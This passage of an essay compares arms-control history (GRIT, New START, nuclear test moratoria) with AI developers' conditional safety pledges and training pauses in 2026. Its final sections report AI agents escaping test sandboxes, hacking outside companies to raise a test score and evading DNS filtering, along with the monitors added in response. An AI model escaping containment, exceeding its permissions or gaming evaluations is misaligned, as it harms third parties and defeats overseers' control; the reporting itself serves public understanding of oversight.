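6. keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing.

The last rule separates GRIT from tit-for-tat, in which a party takes one cooperative step and takes another only if its rival responds. Bunn and Holloway illustrate the difference with 50 warheads due for removal from missiles. A tit-for-tat player would remove them, tell the press and wait. A GRIT player would also say that more removals were coming and invite the rival to join in. They distinguish both from conditional reciprocity, such as an offer to remove 100 warheads if the rival does the same.

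Enthusiasts of GRIT usually cite Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric tests as its first trial, though Bunn and Holloway class the pledge as conditional. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, but the arms control researcher Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book, sent by a man in Michigan. She also counts Bush's 1991 initiative as a case of GRIT.

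George H. W. Bush announced his September 1991 nuclear cuts before making them and invited a Soviet response without demanding one. The announcement surprised Moscow. Bunn and Holloway found it hard to believe that nobody had consulted the Soviet side, but Bush telephoned Gorbachev only on the day of the speech. A second round followed in January 1992, when Bush announced cuts to new bombers and missiles and Yeltsin responded the next day.

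But Bush did not start small, and he varied his steps little, since nearly all of them concerned nuclear weapons. Most importantly, Osgood designed GRIT to wear down a hostile rival's distrust, and by September 1991 little of that hostility was left. The Soviet reply came within eight days, too soon to reflect a gradual change in attitude. Each government already wanted to get rid of most of these weapons, and Washington cared more about securing the Soviet ones than keeping its own. As with Nixon and biological weapons, restraint was attractive whatever the other side did.

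*Following START*, published in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, argues that the United States took significant risks by moving first. There was certainly some risk, since Moscow might have kept its weapons where they were. But Bush could have reversed the withdrawals, though not the destruction, and thousands of long-range warheads remained in place on both sides. By 1980 Osgood himself was putting much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the rival took advantage.

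A better test of GRIT came in December 1988, when Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. He also promised to remove 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said the cuts would effectively end the threat of a surprise attack on Western Europe. Over the next 18 months, NATO gave up a planned nuclear missile, agreed to negotiate on combat aircraft and promised to use nuclear weapons only as a last resort. Soviet generals thought NATO had given too little in return, and many of Gorbachev's critics supported the coup against him in 1991.

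Khrushchev had tried much the same between 1953 and 1961, when he cut Soviet forces by more than two million men. But he kept boasting about Soviet missiles, and the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda by a country that could not afford its army. Khrushchev dropped the latest round of cuts after Kennedy's build-up in 1961.

In their review of 1953 to 1997, Bunn and Holloway conclude that conditional offers worked most often, because they protect a leader from critics at home and reduce uncertainty about what the rival will do. GRIT produced the largest single change, but with an exceptional leader who lost power soon afterwards. Bidgood, drawing on the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, identifies a further weakness in the method, which is that success raises the stakes. Nothing in it ensures that a rival who behaved well over small matters will do so when it has more to gain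 from cheating.

### How Russia answered the end of the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The treaty did not allow the missile defences he wanted against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Russia gave up very little by doing so, because START II had never come into force.

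The United States also signed a new agreement during the notice period. A month before giving notice, Bush had told Putin that he would cut the American arsenal by two-thirds and suggested doing so without a formal deal, as in 1991. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty. In May 2002 they signed the very short Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012 and had no verification rules of its own.

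In 2010 Russia began deploying the Yars, a land-based missile with several warheads, a type START II would have banned. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including the Sarmat heavy missile, the Avangard glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, and said they were a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Avangard entered service at the end of 2019, eighteen years after Bush gave notice of that withdrawal.

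Putin's explanation is partly convincing. The torpedo and the cruise missile make most sense as ways around a missile defence. But Avangard grew out of Soviet work in the 1980s, when President Reagan was planning a missile defence in space. Russia would also have needed something like Sarmat anyway, to replace ageing heavy missiles built by a factory in Ukraine. And the American system was small, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California by 2017, far too few to stop Russia's more than 1,500 deployed warheads.

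Russian planners worried about what the American missile defence system might become once no treaty limited it. President Trump's 2025 plan for a national missile shield, the Golden Dome, will not have reassured them. Russia was poor in 2002, and it also had time to wait, as Jervis would expect, because it could overwhelm any defence the Americans were likely to build for years.

The withdrawal made later bargaining harder. According to Sokov and Potter, President Obama proposed in January 2013 that both sides cut to about 1,000 warheads through a joint declaration. Russia refused to discuss lower numbers unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

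### Inspectors under New START

New START, which Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, came into force on 5 February 2011 and gave the two countries seven years to reach its limits. The table compares these limits with the totals each side declared for September 2022, the last time both did so.

| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
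| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. For missiles, it counted the warheads actually on board, a number satellites cannot determine. Twice a year, each side gave the other a detailed list of its forces, with a unique identifying number for every missile and bomber. Each side also notified the other when a missile or bomber moved or changed status.

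Each side could then make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design. The inspectors then counted the objects under the covers.

Inspecting one missile at a time can still expose cheating on a large scale. If a country had secretly put an extra warhead on one missile in ten, a year's ten inspections, each of a randomly chosen missile, would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two years of inspections would raise this to 88%. A country that added only a few warheads might escape detection for much longer, but so few would hardly matter.

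Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia and the United States extended the treaty for five years in 2021, the only extension it allowed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred inspectors from its bases, and on 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western help for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. Russia still promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

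Within four months, the United States responded in kind. It stopped sending its twice-yearly data, then its notifications, and revoked visas for Russian inspectors. Like Russia, it said it would respect the limits. Both sides had escalated by withholding information, but neither announced that it would add weapons.

Without inspections, American confidence declined slowly. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit in 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite but, as in 1972, was unsure how many warheads the missiles carried.

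### After the limits expired

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep Russia within New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, provided the United States also observed them. The offer did not include a return of inspectors. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not formally accept it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast. If there was such a deal, it produced little. Six months after the treaty ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had turned down Putin's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China.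 A source told the paper that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

Each side can add warheads much faster than it can build missiles. The United States built its land-based missiles to carry three warheads each, had cut them to one by 2014, and has spare warheads in storage. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, complained that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to use this reserve and to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. Mamrov (2026) reported in *Гатилов*, for Russian state television, that Gatilov also conceded that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads.

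The public record since February shows more preparation than deployment, but it comes largely from officials who are arguing for a position. The exchange of warhead counts, which might have shown whether either side was deploying more, ended in 2023. A rapid build-up of silos or submarines would be hard to hide, but extra warheads on existing missiles would not be. Fear of those extra warheads could be enough to make the other side add its own.

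In late September Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration commits the three countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). It sets no limits on weapons, and The Korea Times reported that it had no timetable (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said that the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

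Including China makes the bargaining harder because its arsenal is growing but is still much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing for me to do". Equal limits would let China keep building for years, while a freeze would leave it permanently behind, the grievance that drove Japan out of the naval treaties. China has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but he did not withdraw it either.

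## Nuclear test moratoria since 1985

The superpowers kept testing underground for more than twenty years after 1963. On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally stop testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. He promised to extend the halt if the United States joined it.

The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet moratorium, saying it needed tests to check its weapons and develop the "Star Wars" missile defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. A Federation of American Scientists chronology records that in December 1985 the White House called a complete ban a long-term objective, for a time when security depended less on nuclear weapons. A government with that view would rather have both sides test than both stop. This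 is like the low-risk case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the rivals have no common interest in a deal.

Gorbachev extended the testing halt four times anyway, much as Osgood's rules for GRIT advise. In April 1986, after an American test, the Soviet government said it would resume testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* reported that Western diplomats thought Gorbachev was aiming more at public opinion than at the White House. Then the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and in May he extended the halt again.

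By December 1986, Soviet officials wanted to resume testing. In *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, a secret paper for the party leadership, Zaykov, Sokolov, Dobrynin and colleagues (1986) counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that extending it might harm Soviet security. They also wanted to keep the political credit for the halt, so they proposed to resume only after the first American test of 1987, to test about as often as before, and to offer to stop again whenever the United States did.

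The Soviet government announced the decision that month, and a White House spokesman dismissed it as irrelevant to American policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume*. The United States tested on 3 February 1987 (Owens, 1987, *U.S. Nuclear Testing*), and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

The halt helped with verification. Moscow let a private group of American scientists set up monitoring equipment near its main test site, though it ordered them to switch the equipment off before the first new test, according to NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. In 1988 the two governments let each other's experts measure an explosion at their test sites.

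### The moratoria of 1990–92

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, according to arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis. By then, protests in Kazakhstan had stopped testing at the main site. Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, along with his pledges on tactical weapons, and Yeltsin later extended it. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

In the United States, Congress imposed a moratorium by attaching it to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992, a few days after the last American test. Britain tested its weapons in Nevada, so it had to stop too.

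An American law banned underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). India's tests in May 1998 triggered this escalator clause, but the United States still did not test.

The end of the Cold War had made new warheads less urgent. The United States had also learned a great deal from its 1,054 tests, and from 1993 it funded its laboratories to maintain existing weapons using computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. For these reasons, a rival's test would do the United States little harm. This was still true when China, France, India and Pakistan tested later in the decade.

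### Four countries test

| Tests | Explosions | Main official response | Tests in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, October 1993 to July 1996 | 7 | United States prepares to test, then extends its halt | none |
| France, September 1995 to January 1996 | 6 | protests, mostly from Pacific countries | none |
| India, 11 and 13 May 1998 | 5 (India's count) | American and Japanese sanctions | Pakistan, after 17 days |
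| Pakistan, 28 and 30 May 1998 | 6 (Pakistan's count) | American and Japanese sanctions | none |

When China tested on 5 October 1993, the other four recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing. China had carried out only 38 tests before then and probably wanted to finish developing smaller warheads before a ban. Three months earlier, President Clinton had extended the American moratorium "as long as no other nation tests". China's test released him from that commitment. He ordered the Energy Department to prepare for a test but never asked Congress to approve one, and in March 1994 he extended the moratorium again. His administration had already concluded that American weapons were safe and reliable. It also thought that testing would hurt its campaign to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons.

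France resumed testing because it had a new president. François Mitterrand had kept the moratorium through the first three tests China conducted after the other nuclear powers stopped, but Jacques Chirac announced eight tests within a month of taking office in May 1995. He said France needed them to confirm its weapons were reliable and to collect data for computer simulations, after which it would sign a complete ban. Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors, shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and rioters in Tahiti burned part of the airport. France stopped after six tests. The outcry probably helped shorten the series, though France had always intended to stop by May 1996.

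No nuclear power had much reason to follow France in testing, since France was an ally of the United States and Britain and its tests posed no new threat to Russia. But the French and Chinese tests strained the negotiations for a complete ban, as Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later*.

India's only nuclear test had been in 1974. In December 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for another, and American diplomats talked the Indian government out of it. The evidence they presented probably also showed India what to hide. In May 1998 a newly elected Hindu nationalist government tested without warning, and American intelligence missed the preparations. The prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to Clinton that India had to worry about China, a nuclear neighbour that had attacked it in 1962, and about Pakistan. China condemned the tests but kept to its own moratorium.

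Pakistan had fought three wars with India and had never tested a bomb, and Indian ministers were now talking more aggressively about Kashmir, which both countries claim. Clinton telephoned the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered aid and weapons if Pakistan did not test. But sanctions on India looked weak, and Sharif faced huge pressure at home to test. Pakistan had dug its test tunnels years earlier, so it could respond in 17 days, whereas the United States had taken 236 days to answer the Soviet atmospheric tests of 1961.

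Pakistan tested after India did in 1998 because it had an untested weapon, a hostile neighbour and a site ready for use. The United States was not under the same pressure when China tested in 1993. India and Pakistan both declared moratoria later in 1998 and have kept them. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and no other country tested in response.

### A treaty that is not in force

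Negotiators in Geneva began work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in January 1994. Their conference needed unanimity, and India blocked the text in August 1996, objecting that it set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly instead, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

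The treaty comes into force only when 44 named states, which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, have all ratified it. Nine have not:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, or in Russia's case withdrawn their ratification.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing.

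Requiring all 44 states to join protects each from being the only one to give up testing, but it also lets any one of them keep the treaty from entering into force. By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant and the state broadcaster's site Vesti, but it was still not in force.

### What the monitors can miss

The treaty's organisation in Vienna already runs a monitoring system. When Floyd (2026), its head, described the system in February, 307 of 337 planned facilities were working. They use four methods:

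1. Seismic stations record waves in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which makes strong compressional waves. An earthquake slides rock sideways and usually makes stronger shear waves.
2. Hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
3. Infrasound stations detect very low sounds in the air.
4. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect gases such as xenon.

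Only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear, and a well-sealed underground test may release too little to detect. For instance, the International Monitoring System detected seismic waves from North Korea's 2009 test but no radioactive gas.

The CTBTO's monitoring network can identify explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. It can detect smaller explosions at old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate that such comparisons could reveal underground tests of a few tons or less.

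A country can try to hide a larger test by decoupling it, which means setting it off in a big cavity. This method worried Eisenhower's scientists. Liang cites a 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that the best result on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. By the same arithmetic, a 10-kiloton test could appear to fall below the 500-tonne threshold, but it would need a cavity of the size that Robert Bacher had thought impractical. The tester also could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work.

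Nuclear tests below a kiloton can still be useful. The National Academies thought explosions under 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons. With tests between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could improve its designs and try out compact warheads. The United States did much of this work long ago, so a country that has tested less would learn more from such tests.

For most of these small tests the treaty has a remedy, on-site inspection, but inspectors cannot go anywhere until it comes into force.

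### How small is a nuclear explosion?

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define the term. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty, writes in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five recognised nuclear powers agree it forbids them to cause a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, which is known as the "zero-yield" standard.

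It still permits subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives squeeze nuclear material but the chain reaction dies out. The United States had carried out 34 of these by August 2025 and planned to reach three a year by 2030. In a hydronuclear experiment, the chain reaction briefly sustains itself. The energy released can be tiny, and the two kinds of experiment may look identical from outside.

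Since 2019 the US government has said that Russia has exceeded this limit. Some American critics of the treaty have long suspected that Russia privately interprets it more loosely. Russia denies breaking its moratorium, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the test site.

### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's instruction

In October 2023 Russia's parliament withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Putin signed the law in November. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, report that Russian officials presented this as a response to the American failure to ratify and said Russia was ready to test if the United States did. Russia now held the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. It kept its monitoring stations running and did not resume tests.

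On the evening of 29 October 2025, Washington time, shortly before a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump announced online that because of other countries' programmes, he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. According to Michigan Public's *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing* (2025), he told journalists on 30 October that "with others doing testing I think it's appropriate to do so".

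It was not clear what Trump had ordered. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests were "system tests" without nuclear explosions, according to the Associated Press (2025). But in a television interview recorded two days earlier, Trump had accused Russia and China of testing secretly deep underground and had given an ambiguous answer when asked about detonations, according to Russia Matters. Later in November, officials from the nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories planned to tell the White House that explosive tests were not tenable, according to a news report carried by the University of Arizona, but a White House official repeated the instruction.

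Putin replied on 5 November that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or any other party tested. He also asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for testing. His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended starting preparations at once and said the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya could be ready quickly.

### The accusation against China

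In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) said that "equal basis" referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He accused China of carrying out one on 22 June 2020, hiding it by decoupling, and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Christopher Yeaw, another American official, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur that was neither an earthquake nor mining.

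The United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test. China called the accusation groundless and an excuse for American testing. Li Song, its ambassador in Vienna, said in an interview that the test-ban organisation had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Six days later, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had given. They were far too weak for the organisation's monitoring system to identify their cause.

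NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal with strong compressional waves, like those from an explosion, but noted that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test. Satellite images did not settle the question either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Even clear seismic proof of an explosion would not show whether it was nuclear or chemical.

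The evidence the United States has published leaves a Chinese test possible but unproven, though it may have more convincing secret evidence. Its position resembles Hull's over the Japanese battleships in 1938, but a naval attaché could at least watch a shipyard, and nobody can now inspect a small underground event from 2020.

In February Yeaw ruled out a return to huge atmospheric tests and said that China and Russia had set the standard, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Taken literally, that standard would mean very small underground tests. U.S. officials might see such tests as proportionate, but Russia and China deny testing and could treat the U.S. tests as the first violation, which would give them a public reason to conduct larger ones.

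### Has anyone tested?

No government has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in September 2017, and nobody has independently confirmed a secret one. In September 2026 Kimball said the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring options. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that in October he told a meeting in New York that no state was openly violating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT).

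The United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September using chemical explosives. The US nuclear weapons agency said the explosion was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) adds that it imitated the method China had allegedly used.

The United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a nuclear test after a president's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. If preparation had begun with Trump's announcement, the test would come between late 2027 and late 2028. Safety and environmental rules account for much of the delay, and a president could waive them in an emergency. If Belousov was right about Novaya Zemlya, Russia could test soon after the United States did, or even first. China has drilled and built at Lop Nur in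 recent years, which might be preparation for tests or maintenance of an old site.

Russian officials describe American intentions more strongly than Kimball does. On 24 September 2026 Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, called Trump's instruction "in fact a direct threat" to the moratorium, according to Vesti. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, told Kommersant that Russia would have to respond if the United States or others tested. He also said Russia was keeping to its moratorium, Vedomosti reported. Russia has made the same conditional commitment for more than three years, though its officials have become more openly alarmed.

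Some former Trump officials favour testing. One argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China combined, and in 2020 supporters of a test thought it might help bring both countries to the negotiating table. Most of the experts Losey consulted for *Experts* (2025) instead expected other countries to test too and catch up. China's relative inexperience supports their view, since it has only 45 known tests to learn from. Floyd warned in November 2026 that any test could start a "domino effect", the Russian agency Sputnik reported.

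Inspections would be an easier way to answer suspicions about very small tests. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. The three countries could do this before the treaty comes into force. By October 2026 the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). The visits could not establish what happened at Lop Nur in 2020, but regular access with the right instruments would make it harder for China to test there secretly and easier for it to disprove a false accusation.

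## AI companies' pauses and conditional pledges

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may become. The closest thing to one is the safety policy that each leading developer writes for itself and can rewrite at any time. These policies cover frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google have published policies that depend partly on what their rivals do.

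### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

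This is an escalator clause, like the one in the 1936 naval treaty, but without the consultation and the three-month wait. OpenAI would decide alone whether it had met its own conditions.

The clause is based on the idea that once a dangerous system is on the market, holding back a similar one protects few people. That may be true of a single release, but if several companies reason this way, each can use another's lower standards to justify lowering its own. The promise to stay stricter than the rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because a company without such a rule could keep cutting its safeguards while the others followed, staying only slightly stricter.

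Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Google's own adoption of them "may depend on" whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them. This is a conditional commitment, and no company will adopt the measures if each waits for the others to do so first.

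Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let the company lower its safeguards in much the same circumstances as OpenAI's policy does. The third version of Anthropic's policy apparently differs. A commenter on the fictional piece *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes it as requiring Anthropic, when it is ahead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The delay would last until the company had a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or had used up its lead. If this second-hand quotation is accurate, the promise resembles the high-risk case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. It would restrain Anthropic very little when the companies were nearly level.

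### A call in June and a letter in July

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. It also warned that AI might be approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

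Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification, but no mechanism for that existed. It was not offering to stop alone. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic thought a lone pause would achieve much less, because the company would fall behind while its competitors carried on.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, and they broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

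Employees of the leading American developers then published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Reports put the number of signatures between 1,100 and 1,300. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* quotes the letter's request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording.

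The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but neither they nor the companies promised to slow down. Axios called their situation a prisoner's dilemma. If the executives meant what they said about the danger, a stag hunt is at least as good a description, because each would rather slow down with the others than race ahead alone. Each would then mainly need proof that the others had slowed down too.

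### The summer pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates it to August and gives its length as two weeks.

The break-in was only one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, described tighter security, wider monitoring and more research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved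 resources to safety.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards as a result, and OpenAI prepared to release Astra with them.

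Anthropic disclosed at about the same time that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had reported two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports three escapes, which Anthropic found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Outside testers had misconfigured their networks, and the models attacked real systems during what was supposed to be a closed test. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

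Each company paused after its own accidents, so these pauses were not an exchange of concessions. Anthropic also revealed its pause only afterwards, too late to reassure a rival or invite one to join. Osgood's rules for GRIT require the initiator to announce each step beforehand for those reasons.

Both companies used the time to add automatic controls. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's monitoring blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and calls a human. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He thought preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

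### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

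Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thought that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, a permanent place inside it. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
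2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other two steps depended on others, and he accepted that democracies could not safely slow down by more than their lead over China.

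Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that rivals responded quickly. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and Altman agreed an hour and a half after that. In the evening, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

Altman went further than Musk and Hassabis, whose posts, as Berkowitz quotes them, committed their companies to nothing. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that putting safety first would involve trade-offs.

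### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September an OpenAI agent with a search task got out of its test environment. It found a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报.

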